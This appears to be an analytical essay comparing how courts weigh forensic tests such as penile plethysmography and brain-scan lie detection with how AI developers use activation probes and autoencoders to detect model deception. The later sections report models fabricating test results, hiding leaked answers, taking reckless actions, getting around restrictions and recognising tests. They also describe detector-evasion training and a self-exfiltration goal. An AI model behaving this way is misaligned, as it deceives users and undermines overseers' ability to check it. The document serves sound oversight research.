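Canadian judges may not use PPG to decide whether a man is guilty, but they regularly use it to decide what happens to him afterwards. Purcell and colleagues found 349 decisions between 1983 and 2012 that mentioned it, with the rate reaching 25 to 30 a year. Some of these cases concerned child custody, but most were criminal prosecutions, in which judges used the results mainly to assess a man's risk of reoffending and his prospects in treatment.

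A Canadian court can indefinitely detain someone it designates a dangerous offender. In *R. v. Pike* (2002), a man facing that designation argued that the judge should exclude his PPG results because the Supreme Court had already rejected the test. The appeal court disagreed because that ruling had concerned only proof of guilt.

There is some logic in the looser standard at sentencing. A judge has to estimate the risk of reoffending even without PPG, and a weak predictor can improve a rough estimate. Prosecutors at sentencing also tend to rely on positive results, which are much more informative than the negative one in *R. v. J.-L.J.* But a prediction requires an inference from preference to conduct, which a diagnosis does not. Indefinite detention is also harsher than the outcome of most convictions, so low stakes can't justify the looser standard.

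Some of the expert testimony was careful. In one case, an expert explained that only about 55 of 100 men who had admitted a strong sexual interest in young children would test positive. In a second case, an expert said that laboratories differed so much that a man might receive a diagnosis at one but not at another. But another expert told a court that "the penis never lies", though he added that a negative result doesn't rule out a deviant interest.

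Experts in a 2011 case said that a positive test for pedophilia was the factor "most highly correlated" with sexual reoffending. Purcell and colleagues warn that a judge could take this to mean the correlation is high, when it means only that the other factors correlate less. The Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, a scoring system that includes PPG, adds one point out of a possible 51 for a deviant result. The more widely used Static-99R leaves PPG out, probably because its developers wanted a scale that evaluators without a PPG laboratory could use.

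Negative results caused more trouble. One expert testified that they have "no predictive value" because laboratories set a high threshold for calling someone deviant. But if a positive result makes a preference more likely, a negative one must make it less likely, at least slightly. In another case, an expert diagnosed a sexual interest in minors despite negative results, because he thought the man had tried to suppress his responses. The judge listed the possible suppression among the reasons for a harsher sentence. If evaluators explain away negative results like this, the test can hardly help a man, though it can still harm him.

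Tennessee law requires a risk assessment before a judge sentences most sex offenders. The board that oversees these assessments endorses guidelines that allow PPG, so the results often reach the judge as part of a longer report. In *State v. Pierce* (2004), the state's supreme court held that polygraph results are inherently unreliable and barred them from these reports. It expressed no opinion on the defendant's PPG test because he hadn't challenged it.

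A lower court did discuss PPG in *State v. Edwards* (2012). Edwards had taken a PPG test with extra sensors for sweating and breathing, which were supposed to detect faking. The firm that evaluated him rated him a moderate risk and advised against letting him serve his sentence in the community. A second firm also rated him a moderate risk, but saw no clinical reason to keep him out of community treatment. Its vice president testified that the first firm's PPG test was unreliable. The appeal court agreed that nobody had shown the test to be reliable, and wrote that the trial judge shouldn't have relied on the first firm's report. But it had already thrown out the conviction for lack of evidence, so its remarks on PPG don't bind other courts.

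*Penile Polygraphy* proposes to admit PPG at sentencing under conditions modelled on New Mexico's polygraph rule. Examiners would have to be qualified, tests would have to meet minimum standards, and offenders would have to consent. Offenders could also challenge the results and retake a badly run test. These safeguards are sensible, but the argument for admitting the results is weaker. The note accepts that PPG may be too unreliable to prove deviant arousal, but suggests using it to check whether a man has reported his arousal truthfully. A mismatch shows that he lied only if the test is right about his arousal, so the second use needs the same accuracy as the first.

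### Refusal, consent and young people

A man's decision to take or refuse the test can itself affect his sentence. In the Canadian cases that Purcell and colleagues reviewed, some judges treated refusal as a sign that a man was unwilling to face his problem. In *R. v. Hogg* (2011), Ontario's appeal court found a man's refusal consistent with his failure to acknowledge any deviance, and upheld his indefinite detention. Other judges treated agreement to take the test as a sign of remorse or motivation, whatever the result. One judge approved of a man who had paid for his own assessment before sentencing.

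Refusal is evidence of a preference only if men who have the preference refuse more often than men who don't. A man might also refuse because he finds the test degrading, has religious objections or fears a false positive. Suppose 40% of men with the preference refuse and 30% of men without it do. Refusal would then raise the probability that a man has the preference from 50% to just 57%. None of the judges had figures like these. Judges mostly concluded instead that a man who refuses the test will also resist treatment. That is more plausible, but it also needs evidence. Tennessee's supreme court avoided the problem for the polygraph by barring testimony about whether a defendant had agreed to take one.

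These inferences also make consent less free. Doctors must ask for consent before a PPG test, but a man who refuses may face a longer sentence. Canadian law requires a man's consent before treatment can be a condition of his probation, yet some probation orders that Purcell and colleagues found required men to take whatever tests their probation officer chose, including PPG. One order in British Columbia included the words "with your consent". Courts can order treatment without consent for some other sentences served in the community.

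The problem is worse for adolescents, who depend on adults and may understand less about what they can refuse. British Columbia used PPG on young offenders until 2010, when civil liberties groups protested and the province suspended it. A year later, the province's Representative for Children and Youth, an independent official, recommended against using it on young people at all. The scientific case for testing adolescents was also weaker, because in one study their responses to some of the recordings were barely consistent from one day to the next.

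### PPG as a condition of release

In the United States, the main dispute has been over testing men who have served their prison terms. Federal judges can set conditions for the years of supervision that follow, and some ordered sex offenders to take PPG tests whenever a probation officer asked. An appeals court approved such a condition in 2003 because the test could be useful in treatment.

Three years later, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set a higher standard in *United States v. Weber*. Judge Marsha Berzon (2006) wrote the opinion for the court, which covers the western states. Matthew Weber had pleaded guilty to possessing illegal images of children. His release conditions included a treatment programme that could use the polygraph, a viewing-time test and PPG. He objected only to PPG. The trial judge kept the condition but said Weber could ask for a hearing later if he thought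 a test medically unnecessary.

Berzon ruled that this put the burden on the wrong side. Before the judge imposed the condition, the government had to show that PPG was reasonably necessary for this particular man and that less intrusive methods would not be enough. She listed interviews, a card-sorting task, viewing-time tests and the polygraph as possible alternatives. The judge also had to explain the decision on the record, ordinarily after hearing from an expert.

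Her main reason was that the test is so intrusive: it can take two or three hours and examines a man's body and his private thoughts. She also reviewed doubts about its accuracy, including faking and the lack of standard procedures. One survey had found that 76% of PPG technicians had at most a week of training and another 18% had none. There was also little evidence about men like Weber. One research review she cited defined sex offenders as men who had coerced women or had sex with children, and said PPG had little or no application to men who had committed other sexual offences.

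Judge John Noonan agreed with the result but wanted to ban the procedure completely. He thought it violated a prisoner's dignity whatever its benefits, and wrote, "There is a line at which the government must stop." His objection would apply however accurate the test was, but under Berzon's ruling a more accurate test would be easier to justify. *Penile Plethysmography Testing for Convicted Sex Offenders* (Harlow and Scott, 2007) points out that the court didn't specify how much evidence the government would need to prefer PPG to the alternatives.

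The ruling made it harder to impose PPG by default. The Ninth Circuit (2015) later considered a condition that required "physiological testing" without naming PPG. The government conceded that the condition didn't cover PPG, and the court told the trial judge to say so explicitly if he imposed a similar condition again.

In *United States v. McLaurin* (2013), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, went further. David McLaurin's only conviction for a sexual offence was in 2001, for taking topless photographs of his 13-year-old daughter. Ten years later he moved to Vermont and gave the Alabama authorities his new address, but failed to fill in Vermont's registration forms. The judge who sentenced him for this thought he was unlikely to reoffend, yet imposed PPG as a "standard" condition.

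The appeals court struck it down as a violation of his right to due process. To impose such a condition, a judge would have to find that the test's benefits to the man substantially outweighed the harm to his dignity and that no less intrusive method existed. The judge would also have to consider questions much like those in *Daubert*, including whether scientists had reviewed the test and generally accepted it. In this court, then, PPG has to meet something close to the trial standard even after conviction.

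The court also argued that treatment should address "conduct, not ... daydreaming", and that a link between PPG scores and reoffending was irrelevant because a bad score couldn't change McLaurin's fixed sentence. The first argument is incomplete, because treatment might reduce offending by changing what a man is aroused by. In the second, the court overlooked that judges can sometimes change release conditions later, as Berzon noted in *Weber*. The court's stronger argument was that the government had offered no evidence of any benefit to McLaurin. A third appeals court struck down a PPG condition on due-process grounds in *United States v. Rock* (2017), according to Mitchell Hamline law school's summary of the case.

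The intrusion on the man's body influenced these courts most. Weber did not object to the viewing-time test in his conditions, although its accuracy is also disputed. Probing a model's activations involves no bodily intrusion, so developers who do it won't meet this kind of resistance. They will have to set accuracy standards for other reasons.

### The clinicians' case

Many clinicians still defend PPG, and their strongest argument is that they have few alternatives. An interview depends on the honesty of a man who may face a long sentence. Purcell and colleagues cite three researchers who call PPG the best objective measure of deviant sexual interest, though one of them, Fedoroff, directs a clinic that routinely uses the test. In one Canadian case, an expert said a man met the criteria for pedophilia, but the expert was uncomfortable with the diagnosis without PPG or a viewing-time test.

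Clinicians also use PPG to choose and adjust treatment. Canadian judges have recommended it to help decide whether a man should take medication that lowers his sex drive, and later to check whether the medication is working. Richard Laws, a psychologist who once promoted PPG but later lost much of his confidence in it, still accepted its use to select targets for treatment, monitor progress and confront men who deny deviant arousal. Berzon cites Laws's list of uses to avoid: deciding whether someone committed an offence or fits the profile of an offender, searching the general population for offenders, and deciding whether to release a man based on this test alone.

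Courts have generally treated monitoring treatment as the safest use of the tests, but in Jones's New Zealand data, changes in men's scores during treatment did not predict new offences against children. The data therefore don't support a judge's inference that a smaller response means a lower risk.

The field's professional association, now called the Association for the Treatment and Prevention of Sexual Abuse, advises against relying on PPG alone. Its 2014 guidelines, described in *Penile Polygraphy*, apply the same rule to viewing-time tests and the polygraph. The guidelines also tell evaluators to interpret the results alongside a man's offences and other information, and to get his informed consent.

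This is good advice but hard to enforce. If an evaluator lists PPG among ten sources of information, a judge can't tell whether it accounted for a tenth of the conclusion or nearly all of it. A scoring system such as the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide at least gives it an explicit weight. An evaluator who doesn't use one could write down a risk estimate before and after seeing the PPG result, which would show how much the test had changed it.

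### The Implicit Association Test in court

Lawyers in discrimination cases have instead tried to use the IAT to describe bias in people in general. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, older workers laid off in 2009 sued for age discrimination. Anthony Greenwald, the test's main inventor, was to testify that most people have an implicit bias against older people and that this bias could have affected the managers' choices.

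The trial judge excluded Greenwald's testimony in 2015, and an appeals court upheld that decision two years later, though it allowed the workers' suit to continue. Greenwald hadn't tested the managers or studied how they chose whom to lay off. His figures came largely from people who had chosen to take the test online, and nobody had shown that the managers resembled them. Testing the managers would have solved only part of the problem, because a single IAT score is too imprecise to establish one person's bias and such scores are only weakly linked to behavior.

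Other judges have been more willing to admit expert testimony on implicit bias. In *Samaha v. Washington State Department of Transportation* (2012), a federal judge allowed Greenwald to testify about implicit bias in general. Such testimony could correct jurors who think discrimination always requires conscious hostility, but jurors may also treat a fact about most people as evidence about the defendant.

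Italian courts have accepted a version of the IAT that is supposed to reveal memories. In this test, the autobiographical IAT, a person uses two keys to sort obviously true and false sentences, such as "I am in front of a computer", and sentences describing two versions of an event. Sorting should be faster when the version the person remembers as true shares a key with the true sentences. The psychologist Giuseppe Sartori and colleagues introduced the test in 2008 and reported accuracy of about 90% in experiments.

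Two Italian judges relied partly on the test in 2011. In Cremona, the complainant in a sexual assault case took it, and the judge treated her result as support for her account. In Como, experts gave it to a woman who had killed her sister, along with brain scans and genetic tests, partly to check whether her claimed memory loss was genuine. The judge found her partly insane and sentenced her to 20 years instead of life.

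The Cremona case shows a limit that even a perfectly accurate test would have. The test measures which version of an event a person associates with truth, so someone who sincerely remembers an event that didn't happen should get the same result as someone who remembers a real one. The test might therefore help to show that a witness isn't lying, but it can't show that her memory is accurate.

### Brain tests and automated lie detection

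Indian police used brain tests in criminal investigations before any court had examined them closely. In one test, a suspect wears scalp electrodes and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for a pattern that supposedly shows a memory of taking part. In 2008, a judge in Pune convicted a woman of murdering her former fiancé and cited such a test as evidence that she had first-hand knowledge of the crime.

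India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that nobody may force a suspect to take a brain test, a polygraph or an interview under sedating drugs, because that violates the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. Even if a suspect agrees to a test, the results aren't admissible, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. But if a voluntary test leads the police to other evidence, such as a weapon, that evidence can be admitted.

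A test's errors are much less dangerous when police use it to decide where to look for evidence than when a court treats the result itself as evidence. If the test points to the wrong place, the police find nothing, but a wrong result in court may go uncorrected. Auditors can likewise treat a probe's alarm as a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the probe.

In the United States, Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health-care fraud, tried to introduce brain scans in his defence. Steven Laken, who ran a company that sold brain-scan lie detection and had co-authored Kozel's 2005 stolen-object study, scanned him while he answered questions about two sets of billing practices. The first scan indicated that Semrau was truthful, and the second that he was deceptive. Laken blamed the second result on fatigue, repeated that test with shorter questions and got a truthful result.

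The judge excluded the scans in 2010, and an appeals court agreed in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Researchers had tested the method and published their results, so it did well on two of the *Daubert* questions. But its error rate outside the laboratory was unknown, scientists didn't generally accept it for use in court, and Laken had departed from his own procedure by running the extra scan. He also admitted he couldn't tell whether any particular answer was true. Semrau had risked nothing by taking the scans, because the prosecution didn't know about them in advance and he could have kept a bad result to himself.

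Letting people retake a failed test makes them much more likely to pass. If a liar has a 20% chance of passing one scan and can try again after failing, the chance of passing at least once is 36%, assuming the two results are independent. A developer who rebuilds a probe until the model passes gains a similar advantage, so it is important to record every attempt.

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project to develop a lie detector for its borders. Before their journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software would look for signs of lying in their faces. Border guards would then see a risk score. The trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia used volunteers, and no border force adopted the system.

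In an early experiment on about 30 people, some of whom were told to lie, the system had a reported accuracy of about 75%. If it were that accurate for both liars and honest travellers, and one traveller in 1,000 lied, it would flag about 25,000 honest people and 75 liars among 100,000 travellers. In 2019, a reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border and answered 16 questions honestly, and it judged four of the answers false.

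Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's internal documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. EU courts granted him only partial access, largely to protect the developers' commercial interests. Outsiders therefore couldn't fully check a publicly funded system, though answering the *Daubert* questions about testing and peer review requires such checks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't ban AI lie detectors for police and border authorities but classifies them as high-risk, so their developers must meet requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

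## How developers and evaluators use internal evidence about models

AI developers gather their own evidence about a model's internal activity and decide what it means for a release. No judge decides whether the evidence is good enough to use. Developers publish some of it in risk reports and system cards, which are documents that accompany new models.

### Probes for requests and probes for intent

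Some probes monitor models in public use, but they are meant to detect harmful requests, not hidden goals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's work on probes that catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. Specialists can read such a request and mostly agree on whether it is harmful. A developer can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate by checking a sample of flagged requests, and look for misses by paying people to try to get harmful requests past the probe.

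Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes comparisons of this kind. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Developers can make such comparisons whether a classifier reads activations or text, since people can check a blocked request either way.

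A developer can establish that a model's statement is false, and often that the model had the information to know it was false, but nobody can check whether the model meant to mislead anyone. For example, if a model says it ran a test, a developer can check the log of its actions to see whether it did, but not whether it knew it was making up the result.

### What Anthropic reports from inside its models

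Anthropic has published readings, taken from inside models, of deception, awareness of wrongdoing and awareness of being tested. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that in Anthropic's 2025 work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, simply pushing the model's activations along a direction worked better than complex methods.

In April 2026, Anthropic also examined activations from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It used a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the method, lists some of the labels researchers gave the resulting components, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b*, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts, picked those in which a relevant component reached its 99th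 percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behavior.

This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts people should read, but it can't show how common deception is. If the percentile is calculated from the transcripts being screened, each component will flag about 1% of them even if the model never deceives anyone.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that components for concealment and manipulation were also active when the model actually misbehaved. In some of these episodes, the model searched a computer's running programs for login details and got around restrictions. But such transcripts are full of passwords and security barriers, so the components may have been responding to that subject matter rather than to the misbehavior. A fairer test would compare these transcripts with ones in which the model ran the same commands with permission.

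In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, a clearer rule probably wouldn't fix the behavior, though it might help a model that doesn't realize it is breaking one.

The Mythos 5.1 card, from September, describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes the activations at one token and produces an English description of them. A version of Claude, acting as an investigator, used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. The investigator worked mostly on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

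In some transcripts, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out. In others, it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning at length about whether to take it. Sometimes it took a major step that the user hadn't requested, while internally representing the user as having approved it. That would be a mistake about permission rather than knowing disobedience.

In one long simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well and kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the NLA described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model wrote that it might be in a roleplay or a consistency test. That remark gives the NLA's description some independent support, though the model may not have suspected a test until later.

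Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company reported how often a judge scored the model's transcripts 6 or higher for test awareness that affected a choice. According to cheema, the share rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

The true shares behind that rise depend on how often the judge gives a 6 by mistake. Assuming it never misses a real case, if it wrongly gives a 6 to 5% of the other transcripts, the share of real cases rose from 28% for Opus 5 to 40% for Mythos 5.2. If it wrongly gives a 6 to 30% of them, the share rose from 3% to 19%.

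### What rests on the readings

Anthropic's risk decisions have relied partly on internal evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" among several reasons to think that a model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment. Other reasons came from testing whether the model could sabotage work and whether its written reasoning was faithful. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos Preview didn't have "dangerous coherent goals" that would increase the main risks, although earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing.

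Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere as "very unlikely", on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the training that the models actually received, and the alignment assessment. These grounds aren't fully independent. If Anthropic's assessments can't detect some kind of hidden goal, the clean record of earlier models and the clean result for a new one could both be wrong.

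The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a critical reading of the report, sums up part of the argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". That reasoning is sound if the search was good. Suppose the chance of a hidden goal is 10% before a search that never gives false alarms. A clean result lowers it to about 2% if the search would miss a fifth of such goals, but only to about 9% if it would miss nine-tenths.

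When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in the August report. It based the change on the models' conduct in recent cybersecurity tests, not on their activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the November model is still low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by general impression whether a model has crossed a threshold.

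Developers of these methods also acknowledge that much work remains. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations. Anthropic is therefore already using such readings in its assessments while it evaluates how good they are. At Google DeepMind, Nanda wants researchers to judge interpretability methods by their performance on measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals.

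Lindsey also describes a growing use of internal evidence to investigate incidents. In these cases, investigators already know what the model did and want to know why. They don't have to find one bad conversation among millions, so false alarms are less of a problem than in general monitoring.

### Who can check the readings

Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in an earlier probe because its makers had released their code and used an open model. Anthropic doesn't release Mythos's weights, the numbers that define the model, so outsiders can check a reading of Mythos only with the access Anthropic gives them.

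In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

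METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether its models have hidden goals. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

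This is much better than a developer's unsupported word, because someone outside the company has seen the evidence. But other researchers can't find METR's mistakes without seeing the evidence it relied on. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* used a related safeguard, in which METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had also been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend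 on it financially. An assessor that hopes to sell itself to a developer has a similar conflict of interest.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A useful repeatable test of a developer's probe would let evaluators choose the cases, keep the labels secret and run the probe at a threshold fixed in advance. They could then publish the error rates without revealing how the developer trained the model.

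### One reading, examined as a court would examine it

The clearest claim in the Mythos 5.1 card comes from a chat in which the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. The model had no tools for running code, but it wrote in its notes that the second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. At those words, the NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic took this as a sign that the model knew its results were false.

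A court would first separate the claim that the model made a false statement from the claim that it knew the statement was false when it wrote it. The chat alone proves the first, and only the second depends on the NLA reading. The model might instead have written the statement out of habit, because programmers' notes often report test results.

The card's account of the NLA doesn't report how well it detects awareness of fabrication in cases with known answers, but Anthropic could test this. It could let the model actually run both strategies and write the same sentence, then check whether the NLA's description changes. In another version, a user could paste in genuine results. Anthropic also has coding tasks in which the solution has leaked into the files, and Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic could use logs to identify which answers the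 model found, so these tasks could provide labelled cases of leaving out a source, though not of intending to conceal it.

The most serious confounder is the rest of the chat. The activations at one token carry information about earlier text, including the fact that the model had no tools. The NLA might therefore describe the result as invented because of that context, even if the model doesn't represent it that way. A polygraph examiner who has read the police file may likewise call a chart deceptive because of the file. To test whether the model does represent the result as invented, researchers could weaken the supposed representation of fabrication and see whether the model becomes more likely to defend the false result.

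A simpler check would be to ask the model whether it had run the game. In their Appendix B, Cooney and colleagues group evidence of a model's beliefs into behavior, internal activity and how the belief formed. Here the strongest evidence is how the belief formed, since the chat gave the model everything it needed to know that it had not run the game. If the model admitted this, that would add behavioral evidence. The NLA's description may well be correct, but much of the evidence for it comes from outside the NLA.

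The reading's stability is also uncertain. The analysis used only activations from an early snapshot of the model, and training continued afterwards. The investigator also chose where to look, so another run might have found different passages. Searching many tokens makes a striking mistake more likely. If an NLA produced an alarming description by mistake at one token in 1,000, a transcript of 20,000 tokens would contain about 20 such descriptions. Human review reduces this problem, but reviewers who know a passage was flagged may be too ready to agree.

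No error rate has been published for this use, so this example uses hypothetical ones to show how the base rate affects accuracy. Suppose the method reports knowing misconduct in 80% of the transcripts that contain it and in 10% of the others. If half of the flagged transcripts contain it, 89% of the reports are correct. In ordinary use, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If knowing misconduct occurred in 0.01% of them, only about one report in 1,250 would be correct. Models may invent test results more often than that, but the example shows that accuracy on flagged transcripts wouldn't carry over to general monitoring.

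The judgment that the model had no significant misalignment rested on this reading. Anthropic noted that the findings were consistent with those from earlier models and that none indicated a significant concern. That consistency suggests the new model is no worse than the earlier ones, but not that any of them is safe. Anthropic should say in advance which readings would delay a release. Otherwise it can explain away any finding afterwards, as some experts did with negative PPG results.

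Under the *Daubert* factors, the method is testable, but its error rate for this purpose is unknown. A judge could accept the chat as proof of a false statement but would have good grounds to exclude the NLA's account of what the model knew. An engineer looking for invented test results to fix can still use that account as a lead.

### The argument that could clear a model

Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder than investigating one suspicious sentence, because someone has to show that the detector would have found the goal. Cooney and colleagues sketch the most careful case of this kind in their Appendix A, to justify the confident claims that the strong hope requires. One such claim is that the probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control is below 5%. Their sketch breaks the claim into smaller claims, the evidence for each,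 and the assumptions that connect them.

The central evidence would come from a contest in which a red team trains models to lie about what they believe, and a blue team uses a detector to identify the lies without raising too many false alarms. The contest estimates how often the detector misses a lie. The developer then has to argue that the detector wouldn't miss lies from the real model more often.

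One of three gaps that weaken this argument is the circularity that affects all model organisms. The red team can use only lies that some method can expose, which may make the contest too easy. For instance, a model whose written reasoning reveals its belief may also be easier for a probe to catch than one that reveals nothing.

Another gap is that a capable model might recognize the contest and lie in an easily detectable way, saving subtler lies for real use. Cooney and colleagues think training models to evade detectors could help, because researchers can measure and reward evasion. But such training might change the model's beliefs or make them harder to verify.

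Finally, the red team has far less computing power and data than the developer had for training the real model. If ordinary training happened to favor lies that the detector misses, a small team might never produce lies that are as hard to detect. In their own experiments, Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to evade their detectors.

A calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Let *m* be the miss rate in the contest and *q* the chance that the result doesn't apply to the real model. If the detector misses every lie when the result doesn't apply, then

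*overall miss rate = (1 − q) × m + q*.

The table shows the probability of a hidden goal after a clean reading, for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Probability beforehand | Miss rate in the contest (*m*) | Chance the result doesn't apply (*q*) | Probability after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 3% |

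With a 20% chance that the result doesn't apply, even a detector that caught every lie in the contest would leave a 17% probability of a hidden goal. Better contests would therefore help more than a slightly better probe. The last row meets the 5% target mainly because it starts at 10%. A developer would have to justify that starting figure with other evidence, such as what it knows about the model's training. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone can make the full argument with high confidence yet.

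### Trusting a clean reading or acting on a false alarm

How certain a developer should be before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting on a false alarm costs *F* and failing to act on a real problem costs *M*, it is worth acting when the probability of a problem is above

*F ÷ (F + M)*.

A court that considers convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A developer that considers releasing a model with a dangerous hidden goal 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one should delay the release if the probability of such a goal is above 1/101, or about 1%.

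There are good reasons for this difference. A man whom a court wrongly detains can't get those years back, while a developer can retest a delayed model and release it later. A missed problem can also spread much further in AI, because every copy of a released model could have the same hidden goal, while a missed preference in a person concerns only him. In both cases, though, a miss may harm other people.

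False alarms about models still cause problems. Users lose a useful tool, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Even a mild response can backfire. When a safety classifier stops Fable 5.1, another model may take over the conversation, and Anthropic found that these replacements behaved slightly worse on several measures. Retraining a model until the alarm stops is riskier, because it can teach the model to evade the detector. Wrongly shutting down or altering a model might also harm the model itself if it has interests of its own, a possibility Anthropic takes seriously enough to assess model welfare.

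A developer that took the 1% limit literally couldn't release any of the models in the table, even after a clean reading. It would need safeguards that work whether or not the model has a hidden goal, such as limits on the systems the model can reach and human approval for irreversible actions. The developer could then respond to a suspicious reading by tightening the limits and investigating, without first proving what the model intended.
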